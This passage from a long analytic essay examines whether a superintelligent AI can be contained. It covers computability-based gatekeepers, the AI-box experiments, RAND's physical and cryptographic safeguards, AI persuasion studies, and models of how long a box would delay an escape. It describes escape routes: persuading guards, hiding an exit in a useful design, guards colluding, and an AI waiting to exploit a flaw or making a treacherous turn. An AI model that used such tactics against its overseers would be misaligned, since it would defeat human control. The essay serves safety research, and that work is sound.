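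A proof can also go out of date if the AI rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that people can verify a fixed system at one moment, but shows that no algorithm can determine, for self-modifying systems in general, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This result, too, is about a method that has to work for every system. Engineers could demand a new proof before each change, or they could use a fixed filter that lets out only "yes" or "no", however much the AI changes. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only narrow AI can stay certified therefore seems too strong, at least for simple properties of the output. He is more convincing when he treats such measures as trade-offs that each give up some generality, speed or exactness.

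### Refusing every program without a proof

A gatekeeper that doesn't have to be fair to harmless programs has a much easier job. This one always reaches a decision:

```
Gate(R):
    search for one hour for a proof that R never calls HarmHumans
    if the search finds a proof, run R
    otherwise, delete R
```

Suppose we submit HaltHarm with the Goldbach program as $T$. The gate finds no proof within the hour, so it deletes the program. This destroys a harmless program if Goldbach's conjecture is true and prevents harm if it is false. Nobody gets hurt in either case, and the gate doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

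This also answers an objection from Iyad Rahwan, who co-authored the theorem. In *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release about the article, he says that a containment algorithm might stop working. People would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm unusable. This is a serious problem if the AI is running during the check, but if the AI stays switched off until the check succeeds, a check that never finishes only means that the AI never runs.

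The 2021 article includes a passage on approximate solutions that is not in the preprint. It concedes that people make progress on incomputable problems by accepting approximate answers, but concludes that the error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small, not zero. It does not distinguish false alarms from missed harms. A gate that refuses whatever it cannot prove safe makes many errors, but they are all false alarms, provided its proofs are sound and its definition of harm is right.

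Pérez-Acle shows that such a gatekeeper can eventually detect every violation of a prohibition like "never open the safe" by watching a program run, but no set of checkable rules can clear every safe program. A longer rulebook clears more of them, yet any sound rulebook of $n$ bits still leaves out some safe program about $n$ bits long. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficulty comes mostly from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. A superintelligence could write such programs, but a gatekeeper that refuses by default would delete them.

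Pérez-Acle considers a rule that a program's published output must be the same whichever of two secret memos it received. If one run publishes another word and the other goes quiet, an observer cannot always tell whether the quiet run has stopped, which would be a leak, or is only slow. So checkable evidence cannot always confirm that a program leaks, or that it doesn't. This is a problem for anyone trying to detect every leak of the kind that worried Lampson, though a program that never receives the memo cannot leak it.

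Checks on the form of a program are often much easier than checks on its behaviour. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, but Gumbau Mezquita notes that it does not cover properties of the program's description. If a programming language doesn't allow programs to create new instructions while running, a gate can search the text for the instruction HarmHumans and refuse any program that contains it. The gate would refuse such a program even if the instruction would never run. Compilers use conservative checks like this, which *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes as giving up some flexibility in exchange for guarantees.

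Melo and colleagues suggest building AIs from a finite set of parts and operations already proved to have the desired property, so that anything assembled from them has it too. They also describe a method that doesn't require analysing the model. If the model always finishes running, a second program can check each output and replace any that fails with a harmless dummy output. An agent that works in a loop might never finish, but a counter can force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing the checking program.

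That difficulty is a good reason not to be too optimistic about any of these schemes. HarmHumans is a single instruction in the toy programs, but a real AI could do harm through a long series of ordinary actions, or through a message that persuades its reader to do something foolish. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. If they are right, a strict gate would reject every superintelligence worth having. But this is a prediction about engineering, which the theorem does not prove.

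### Isolating the machine without judging the program

Suppose HarmHumans works by opening a valve in a chemical plant, and we run HaltHarm on a computer with no connection to the plant. If the program reaches its second line, the valve stays shut. Nobody has to predict whether $T$ will halt, and the computer would be equally safe running any other program that could do harm only by opening that valve. An inspector can check whether a cable connects the computer to the plant without reading any code.

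The proof relies on isolation of this kind. The first line of HaltHarm must be harmless, or Harm might return TRUE because of something $T$ did before halting. Alfonseca and colleagues say that it is harmless because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. They are talking about an abstract machine, so this doesn't show that anyone can isolate a real one. But a proof that relies on an isolated program being harmless can hardly show that isolation is impossible.

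Just before its formal argument, the 2021 article describes a case in which people can contain a superintelligence perfectly while experts test whether it is safe to release. The problem is whether the experts could be certain that it is harmless. So the theorem is about the decision to release an AI from containment that works. If no test can give certainty, the safest policy is to keep the AI contained, which makes good containment more valuable.

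Alfonseca and colleagues discuss isolation separately and raise the familiar objection that a sealed AI is of little use and any channel to the outside brings back part of the risk. Computability theory does not settle whether a real box would contain an AI, because that depends on the hardware and the people who guard it.

### Did the theorem discourage containment research?

The Max Planck Society's press release made a much stronger claim than the proof supports, announcing that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. Manuel Alfonseca was more careful. In Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), he said that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all", and that the theorem would remain a theoretical exercise if nobody ever built an AGI. He had sounded gloomier about the preprint, telling Motherboard that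 it would not be feasible to make sure that such an AI never causes harm. The two statements are compatible, because the theorem rules out a guarantee for every case. Alfonseca and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to CSER.

CSER responded because of the press coverage. It warned that if the popular reading were true, people would have to move resources away from formal verification and AI safety, but it named nobody who had done so. *On Controllability of AI* notes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, which is the kind of reasoning that could lead someone to give up. The paper also acknowledges that pessimism may discourage researchers and divert resources from safety, but it gives no example either.

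The closest case is Tamlyn Hunt's opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt argues that safety measures can only make success more probable, and that working on them encourages companies to build more powerful models. But he relies on a later paper by Yampolskiy and does not mention the theorem. He also writes about AI safety in general and wants a pause in AI development. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Hunt and Yampolskiy again called the control problem unsolvable, but said they would support OpenAI if it stopped developing more powerful models and devoted all its resources to aligning AIs with limited capabilities.

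No funder, company or researcher seems to have publicly cited the theorem as a reason not to research containment. This is only weak evidence that it deterred no one, because people rarely publish their reasons for not starting a project, and the paper's title alone may have put off people who never read the proof. Still, the theorem cannot explain why so few people worked on containment before 2016. Researchers who have since built on it, such as Melo and Pérez-Acle, have asked what people can still guarantee. Similarly, engineers still verify programs even though Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to all software.

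## Could physical limits and human guards hold a superintelligence?

Many writers on AI safety doubt that a secure building and human guards could hold a superintelligence, because people have to read its output to use it, and it might talk them into letting it out. Two researchers at RAND think these writers give up on containment too early. They argue that even a superintelligence must obey mathematics and physics, so engineers might be able to base safeguards on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

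### The output of a useful AI

In 2009 David Chalmers gave a talk about a "leakproof singularity", in which researchers would develop advanced AI only inside simulated worlds. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, lists his conditions. The simulated world must contain no "red pills", named after the pill in *The Matrix* that shows people their world is a simulation. No information may enter from outside, and the researchers must go slowly.

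Keeping information out of the simulation is difficult. The researchers have to watch it, but the AIs inside must not learn how the researchers react, because the AIs could use that knowledge to manipulate them. If the researchers delete every simulation that bores them and continue the ones they like, the surviving AIs will be those whose behaviour pleased the researchers. This selection lets in some information about human preferences, even if nobody sends a message.

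In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) concluded that a strictly leakproof system is either impossible or pointless. An AI can be useful only if it affects people, at least through what they see when they observe it, so its useful output is itself a leak. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly succeed.

The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, but we can't infer from it how much harm can pass through the channel. A mathematician could ask the AI for a proof in a formal language, have a simple program check it, and read only the word "valid" or "invalid". This would be valuable to the mathematician and give the AI very little room to influence anybody. To conclude that the AI will escape, we must also assume that it can do a great deal with whatever channel it has.

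Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that speed alone might let an AI escape confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over several years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, if the guards discussed a request for an hour, the AI would have the equivalent of about 114 years to prepare its reply.

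### A consensus with one reference

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy writes that it is "generally agreed" that capability control methods, which include boxing, are at best temporary and not a long-term solution for controlling a superintelligence. His only reference for this is presumably Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, since he gives the same reference for the division between capability control and motivational control, which comes from that book.

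To show a consensus, Yampolskiy would need a survey, or at least a list of researchers who hold the view, but he cites neither. One book can only show what its author believed. He may well be right about the prevailing opinion, since Chalmers and Vinge had reached similar conclusions before him. But if many people hold an opinion because they have read the same few arguments, their number adds little to those arguments. The claim also doesn't mean that containment is hopeless, because a temporary measure can still be worth having.

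### The AI-box experiments

The best-known evidence that human guards would fail comes from a game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, had met people who thought programmers could safely keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to them, until they were convinced it was safe to release. These people could not imagine anything the AI might say that would make them release it too soon. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI while the other person played the gatekeeper. They would talk by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper refused to release the AI.

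Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, according to *AI in a box*, a forum discussion of the games, although McFadzean had said beforehand that he didn't think it was possible. By his later account, Yudkowsky played three more games for much larger sums, won one, lost two, and then stopped.

In 2002 the players agreed in advance only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote down a fuller set of rules after the second game, though he says that he had already followed the ones for the AI player:

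- The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or into accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to get out.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or for none.
- The gatekeeper alone decides, and may not consult anybody.
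- The AI player supplies the results of any test. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that here it is, and within the game it exists.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky defends the secrecy by saying that anyone who read the conversation could decide that the argument would not have worked on them. That may be true, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether he kept to the rules, or whether his arguments would work outside the game. The person who started the discussion in *AI in a box* thought Yudkowsky probably had kept to the rules, while a friend was very sceptical. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

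Other people have played since, with mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by Tuxedage, but only one was an escape, because he played the other game as the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper released the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a failed attempt to get out, against a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Players choose whether to play and whether to report the result, so we can't calculate a success rate from posts like these. Even if we treated Yudkowsky's five games as a random sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

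The games were meant for people who claim that no argument could ever move a determined gatekeeper, and one gatekeeper who gave in is enough to refute that claim. But the games are a poor guide to how often real guards would fail. As a commenter on the last of those posts points out, a real guard could stop listening, think about the argument overnight or ask other people. The gatekeepers of 2002 also had only $10 or $20 to lose, and they knew that no AI would really go free.

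On the other hand, a real superintelligence would have much more than two hours, could offer real cures, and would be far more capable than Yudkowsky. It also wouldn't need anyone's permission if it could hide a way out in a useful design, a tactic that the game's rules exclude. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which a committee of gatekeepers must agree to the release, but said he didn't have time to run them. His games therefore tested one person with sole authority, an arrangement few people would choose for something this dangerous.

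### RAND's hypothesis

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their 2025 report for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the idea that a superintelligence would be all but omnipotent. They hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards against one, even if perfect containment never exists, but they present this as something to formalise and test. RAND researchers are equally cautious in *Planning and Preparedness*, where they ask what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

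Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe the problem in security engineering terms. *Primitives* are building blocks grounded in physics or mathematics, such as a cipher. *Protocols* define how the primitives work together, such as how two people agree on a key. *Practices* are the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, such as rules about who stores the key and where. A *threat model* describes precisely what the attacker can do. Engineers need one before they can call a system secure, because a lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a locksmith. On this view, a superintelligence is one more attacker to model, with very great but finite abilities.

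The primitives would come from three kinds of limit, the first of which is computational. Trying every possible 256-bit key takes up to $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ attempts, so a machine that tried $10^{30}$ keys a second would need more than $10^{39}$ years. But this assumes that there is no shortcut. Nobody has proved that for most ciphers, and a superintelligence would be good at finding shortcuts.

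Information theory gives a stronger guarantee. In a *one-time pad*, the sender combines a message $m$ with a random key $k$ of the same length, bit by bit, to get a ciphertext $c = m \oplus k$. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the result is 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. Now take any other message $m'$ of that length. Exactly one key, $k' = c \oplus m'$, would have turned it into the same ciphertext, and every key was equally likely. So the ciphertext leaves the probabilities of the messages as they were:

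$$P(m \mid c) = P(m)$$

An eavesdropper who intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad learns only its length. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the ciphertext contains no other information about the message. This guarantee holds only if the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused.

The third limit is physical. An AI can affect something only through a signal, an object or a person that reaches that thing. Even a superintelligence needs such a route, though it might discover one that nobody had thought of.

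### Alice, Bob and AIvan

To show how these limits could combine, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. In this scenario, AIvan can at first find keys stored on a computer, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob add defences as AIvan gets stronger. The table gives the usual purpose of each defence and what it still depends on.

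| Defence | What it is meant to stop | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the key offline | Theft of the key over a network | Nobody carries the key back to a connected machine |
| Faraday shielding (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) | Reading the equipment's radio emissions | The enclosure stays closed, and the people inside are loyal |
| Post-quantum algorithms | Codebreaking with a quantum computer | There is no unknown mathematical shortcut |
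| One-time pad | Codebreaking with any amount of computing | The key is random, secret and used once |

Each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and gives people a better chance of noticing the attack and responding. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't claim that this makes Alice and Bob invulnerable, only secure in the way a bank vault is.

The scenario fits some kinds of containment much better than others. AIvan is an outsider trying to read a message meant for someone else, whereas a confined AI that does useful work takes part in the conversation. Encryption can hide a password from that AI but can't hide the AI's advice from the people who asked for it. The RAND safeguards therefore don't stop the leak that Chalmers described. They are more promising for protecting things an AI might attack, which fits the report's stated purpose of protecting critical infrastructure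 in the United States.

Defending infrastructure such as power grids would count as containment in Barrett and Baum's wide sense. A box restrains only the AI of the laboratory that uses it, but a well-defended power grid is harder for any AI to attack, including one that a careless or malicious group has built from freely available weights.

### Safeguards that people have already defeated

One critic of the RAND report replied that human attackers have already got past most of these safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. A Faraday cage doesn't help if an AI can manipulate someone who works inside it, and neither does a cipher if someone gives away the key. Limiting bandwidth may not help much either, since an AI might need very little. The report, however, suggests that many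 existing safeguards against people might be enough to keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

The critic is right about the practices, but the examples don't show that the primitives failed. Somebody most likely carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive; it did not cross the air gap by radio. The mathematics of one-time pads was also sound. In the 1940s American codebreakers read some Soviet messages encrypted with them only because the Soviets had mistakenly printed some pages of the pads twice.

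This distinction helps the RAND hypothesis less than it might seem to, because an attacker targets the weakest part of a system, and fundamental limits protect only the parts they cover. A better cipher, for example, does not stop a tired employee from carrying data out on a memory stick.

The critic also raises problems of time and scale. The report calls for engineers to evaluate their safeguards repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years, and AI may improve much faster. Defending the world's infrastructure means protecting power stations, water supplies, weapons and networked cars, and an AI might need only one that somebody overlooked. The critic finds the report stronger on human guards.

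### How much do extra guards help?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", because an attacker can use them to bypass a protocol without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt risks discovery. To make persuasion harder, they suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or dividing a secret among them. If three guards each hold one share of a password, the same mathematics as the one-time pad can ensure that any two shares reveal nothing about it. An AI would then have to persuade all three guards to get the password.

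Some invented numbers show what this could achieve. Suppose that the AI can persuade each guard with a probability of 10 per cent, and that the guards fail independently. All three then fail with a probability of $0.1^3$, or 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the AI finds one approach that works on everybody. The probability that all three fail becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.051$$

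or about 5.1 per cent, which is roughly fifty times as high. More guards hardly reduce it:

| Number of guards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

The same trick could work on every guard, such as a forged emergency, a false test result they all rely on, or a convincing argument that a rival laboratory is about to release something worse. Guards with the same employer, training and sources of information would probably share several such weaknesses. An organisation with three guards would therefore do better to give one of them a separate source of information than to hire a fourth.

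The AI may also get more than one attempt. With three independent guards and a fresh attempt every day, a 0.1 per cent chance of success each time adds up to about 31 per cent over a year. Detection changes this a great deal. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that somebody reports a failed attempt, after which the operators shut the AI down for good. The chance that the AI ever gets out is

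$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,d}$$

which is only 0.2 per cent for $s = 0.001$ and $d = 0.5$. This supports RAND's emphasis on detection. It also depends on the guards' ability to recognise an attempt, and a superintelligence could spend months learning about them through remarks that nobody would think of reporting.

### How persuasive AI already is

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but there is now good evidence of how well current models persuade people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement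 again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

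The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. No human persuader's individual estimate was higher than the AI's. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

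The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

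The AI-box games understate the danger, because a human played the AI, and current models already out-persuade every group of humans that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But changing somebody's opinion of a policy, or getting them to give away a few pence, is much easier than making a trained guard break the most important rule of the job. The people being persuaded in those tests had no duty to resist, no colleagues to consult and little to lose. To learn much about guards, we would need an experiment on people who are trying to resist.

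Hackenburg and colleagues examined 49 subgroups, defined by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI's lead held in 45 of them. Choosing guards from different backgrounds may therefore do little to make their failures independent.

The study also suggests a simple defence: slowing the channel down. Limiting the box to one short message every minute and a half would have removed the AI's entire lead over the coached debaters. The AI could still have done harm, since even when slowed it was as persuasive as some of the best human debaters. Schroeder de Witt's objection to limits on leaked bits applies here too, because a superintelligence might depend less on how much it says.

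A waiting period might also help, because a guard who had to confirm a decision later might reverse it. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. But the study doesn't show how much of the effect remained after a day or a week, and an AI that could keep talking during the wait might renew it.

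### Guarding a superintelligence with another AI

All of this assumes that the guards would recognise an escape plan. A superintelligence might find a plan that no human would think to block in advance, or one that no human would recognise in time to stop. Adding more guards would not help against the second kind of plan, even if they were all incorruptible.

Human overseers would also have too much to check. Suppose the AI needs five bad actions to escape and its overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they miss all five is $0.999^5$, or about 99.5 per cent. Even if they check far more, the AI may escape before anyone reacts. They would need to check almost everything at the AI's speed, which only other AIs could do.

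This raises the suspicion that only a superintelligence can stop another superintelligence. Weaker AI guards might miss the same plans that humans miss, while stronger ones might notice a plan and keep quiet about it or join in. If it takes several superintelligences to hold one back, they could take over together if they managed to cooperate, and their owners would have to prevent that too. Containment would then depend on the guards' goals, so the owners would again face the alignment problem.

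The suspicion is strongest for an AI that acts freely in a complicated world, where a harmful action can look like a useful one. In narrower settings, a simple checker can be enough. The mathematician's program, for example, can verify a proof that no human could have found. But an AI that only produced proofs would have limited use, and most people who want a superintelligence want it to do more.

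This pessimism may well have discouraged research. The critic of the RAND report thinks Yudkowsky's games may have helped convince the early AI safety community that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end and that it had to focus on alignment. Another writer also doubts that people with only weak AIs to help them could hold a full superintelligence, but believes pessimism about boxing has led alignment researchers to pay too little attention to restricting what an AI can do, especially for AIs at or slightly above human level. These are two people's impressions, and nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about their reasons. Still, the practical arguments are a more plausible explanation than the computability theorem, because people were already making them more than a decade before it.

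## What is containment worth if it only delays an escape?

Some containment researchers never expected to confine a superintelligent AI permanently. Yampolskiy offered his protocol only as a way to delay an escape. In his IAI article, he calls secure long-term confinement unlikely but hopes the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

This argument from time has four premises:

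1. Confinement will hold the AI for a while.
2. During that time people can study the AI, align it, or decide to shut it down, and they could not do so as safely without the box.
3. They will use the time for this, and nobody else will release an equally dangerous AI before they finish.
4. The box removes more risk than it adds.

If all four are true, confinement is worth having even if it would eventually fail. A laboratory that permanently switches off its AI in week 50 only needs confinement that lasts 50 weeks.

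In February 2025 a writer on an online forum asked why people who worry about AI don't make containment an immediate priority. The writer argued mainly that partial containment still gives people more time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic. Some people compare containing a superintelligence to playing chess against a far stronger opponent. The writer replied that humans set up the board, so they could give themselves a king and three rooks and the AI only a king.

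The chess reply depends on the defenders seeing all the pieces, but an AI could exploit a processor flaw that they haven't discovered. The contrast with alignment is also overstated, because a partial box that fails in the first hour is useless.

Whether a box gains any time depends on what would happen without it. If a laboratory would otherwise run the same AI with an internet connection, the box delays the danger. But if the laboratory would otherwise not build the AI, the box brings the danger forward, because people feel safe enough to switch the AI on. The argument that containment gains time is therefore much better as advice to someone who will build a superintelligence anyway than as a reason to build one.

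### How long would a leaky box hold?

A simple model shows how much time is at stake. The numbers in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate at which a superintelligence escapes. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI escapes in any given week, if it has not escaped already. The chance that the box holds for $n$ weeks is

$$S(n) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 1\%$, the AI escapes after 100 weeks on average. The median is only 69 weeks, because a few boxes that last a very long time pull the average up. A box has about a 59 per cent chance ($0.99^{52}$) of holding for a year and about a 35 per cent chance of holding for two.

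A constant risk is probably too optimistic if the laboratory keeps improving the AI, or if the AI keeps learning about its guards. Suppose instead that the weekly risk starts at 1 per cent and doubles every four months, or about 17.3 weeks. After $t$ weeks it is

$$p_t = 0.01 \times 2^{t/17.3}$$

which reaches 8 per cent by the end of the first year. The chance of holding for that year falls to 17 per cent, and the chance of holding for two years is practically zero. The table also shows what happens if engineers halve the risk at the start.

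| Weekly risk | Average delay | Median delay | Chance of holding for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 100 weeks | 69 weeks | 59% |
| 0.5%, constant | 200 weeks | 139 weeks | 77% |
| 1%, doubling every four months | 34 weeks | 34 weeks | 17% |
| 0.5%, doubling every four months | 47 weeks | 48 weeks | 42% |

Halving a constant risk adds 70 weeks to the median delay. When the risk is growing, halving it adds only 14 weeks, and further halvings never add much more than four months each. So it may matter more to stop the risk from growing than to start with stronger containment. A laboratory could do this by not upgrading the AI while it is confined, or by erasing its memory between tasks so that it can't build on what it learned about the guards.

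The model assumes that the AI has the same chance of escaping each week, regardless of what happened in earlier weeks, which is probably wrong for a superintelligence. The box may have a flaw that the AI will find on the first day, or it may have none that the AI can use. If each is 50 per cent likely, the box has about a 50 per cent chance of holding for a year, but nearly all the danger comes at the beginning. A first month without an escape would then be good evidence that the box works, unless the AI has found the flaw and is waiting for a better moment to use it.

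### A box built like a nuclear power station

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) is the most thorough attempt to lengthen the delay. Its title uses Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts to work against its owners. Turchin set out to combine all the known ideas for confining an AI, ignoring their cost, and arranged them in layers like the safety systems of a nuclear power station.

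| Layer | In a nuclear power station | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Low-enriched uranium, which cannot explode like a bomb | Goals and architecture that make the AI halt harmlessly when something goes wrong |
| Emergency shutdown | Rods that stop the reaction when it speeds up | Limits on self-improvement, and an automatic stop at the first sign of a treacherous turn |
| Barriers | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
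| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways of stopping an AI that has already escaped |

The benefit of independent layers comes from multiplication. Turchin considers about 30 weak measures, each of which fails 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them fail is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$$

so even measures that hardly ever work could stop about 96 per cent of escapes between them.

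As with human guards, a shared weakness could defeat many measures at once. Turchin acknowledges that a powerful enough agent might get through every stage or find a route that bypasses them all. A uranium reactor can't search for such a route. An earthquake or a careless operator can damage several of its layers together, but engineers can study those causes in advance. The analogy also fails for the last layer, because radioactive contamination weakens with time and distance, while an escaped AI could gain resources.

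Turchin doesn't expect much from the barriers. He writes that if people need them, they have most likely failed already, and he gives boxing about a 10 per cent chance of stopping a malevolent AI. He places most of his hope in the second layer. An AI cannot hide its intention to rebel before it has formed that intention, so its owners may have a short time to notice the change. That time might be only a millisecond, and Turchin admits that people cannot read the thoughts of most neural networks.

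He concludes that the whole system could probably hold an AI of about human level but might not hold a superintelligence. He suggests that an AI as capable as about ten people working together could be both useful and safe, and that one equivalent to more than a thousand people could break most of the defences. He calls the figure of ten an intuitive bet and reports no experiments to support either number.

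If Turchin is right, containment gains time mostly before superintelligence exists. A laboratory could confine a human-level AI, prevent it from improving itself, and do alignment research in the meantime. A laboratory that already had a superintelligence could not count on the same delay. The forum writer's claim that a good box would at least provide valuable time is therefore plausible for a human-level AI, but it needs a separate argument for a superintelligence, which the writer did not give.

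In a 2025 reply to the forum post, Turchin wrote that most of its ideas would probably not work now that many copies of chat models run at once and developers publish the weights of some models. The 2021 article had already limited his scheme to a single program on one computer, and warned that no containment system would survive millions of different AIs running for many years.

### Asking an oracle a thousand questions

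An *oracle AI* acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its answers are the useful leak that Chalmers described, and people may act on them without understanding them.

An oracle does make it easier to ration the danger. Turchin counts each use of a very capable AI as one "tick", with some small chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 and people ask only 1,000 questions, they get through all of them safely with a probability of

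$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 90\%$$

Limiting the number of questions put to an oracle AI reduces the total risk of escape, as does limiting the number of weeks it runs. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a week, a laboratory that wants a 90 per cent chance of no escape can run its AI for about ten weeks. A few hundred good answers might be enough to cure a disease, and the oracle could then stay switched off. A self-driving car makes decisions all the time, so it needs a far lower error rate than such an oracle.

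Turchin suggests running the oracle only once, to write the code for a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs. But this makes the one answer much more dangerous, because the code for a new AI is long and hard to check, and the oracle could easily hide something in it. A thousand yes-or-no answers might be safer than that one program, so assuming a fixed risk per question only makes sense if the questions are similar.

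Rationing questions doesn't help if the risk per question is too high. Turchin thinks people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without endangering the world, while an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, whatever they asked it. IQ has no real meaning at 1,000, as he more or less concedes, so his point is only that above some level of intelligence, even one question is too dangerous. Another reply to the forum post questioned whether anyone needs an oracle that intelligent. It estimated that solving ageing or exploring space would take an IQ of 300, and said a superintelligence would be useful only as a weapon against other superintelligences.

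### What would people do with the time?

A delay is only worth something if people use it to make AI safer, and they might instead use it to sell the AI's services or argue about whether the danger is real. Even if they use all of it for alignment, the box may not hold long enough. The forum writer thought alignment might take decades at current levels of investment. If the risk of escape is a constant 1 per cent a week, the chance that a box holds for 20 years is about 1 in 35,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the weekly risk would have to be about 1 in 1,500.

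Advocates of a short delay usually answer that AIs could do much of the alignment research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, discusses this answer but recommends preparing for a long pause because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which no longer exists, aimed to automate alignment research, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team has made this a key focus. But according to the proposal, AI companies have not published detailed plans for doing it.

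The plan also requires early AGIs that are either already aligned or still useful when misaligned. If they are misaligned, somebody has to restrict them while they do alignment research and check their work for sabotage. So the plan that would make a short delay sufficient may itself depend on containment, or at least on AI control.

The same is true of plans to pause at the last moment. One recent analysis of when to introduce advanced AI found that, under many assumptions, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. During such a pause the AI already exists, and somebody has to keep it from acting. The analysis also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and a pause with weak containment could be an example.

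Shutting an AI down takes much less time than aligning it. If researchers see clear signs within three months that a confined AI is hostile, they can shut it down within minutes, so the box only has to hold for those three months. The argument that containment buys time is therefore most convincing when the laboratory has decided in advance what would make it stop, and much weaker when the laboratory intends to keep the AI running until it has solved alignment, however long that takes.

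### Rivals and false confidence

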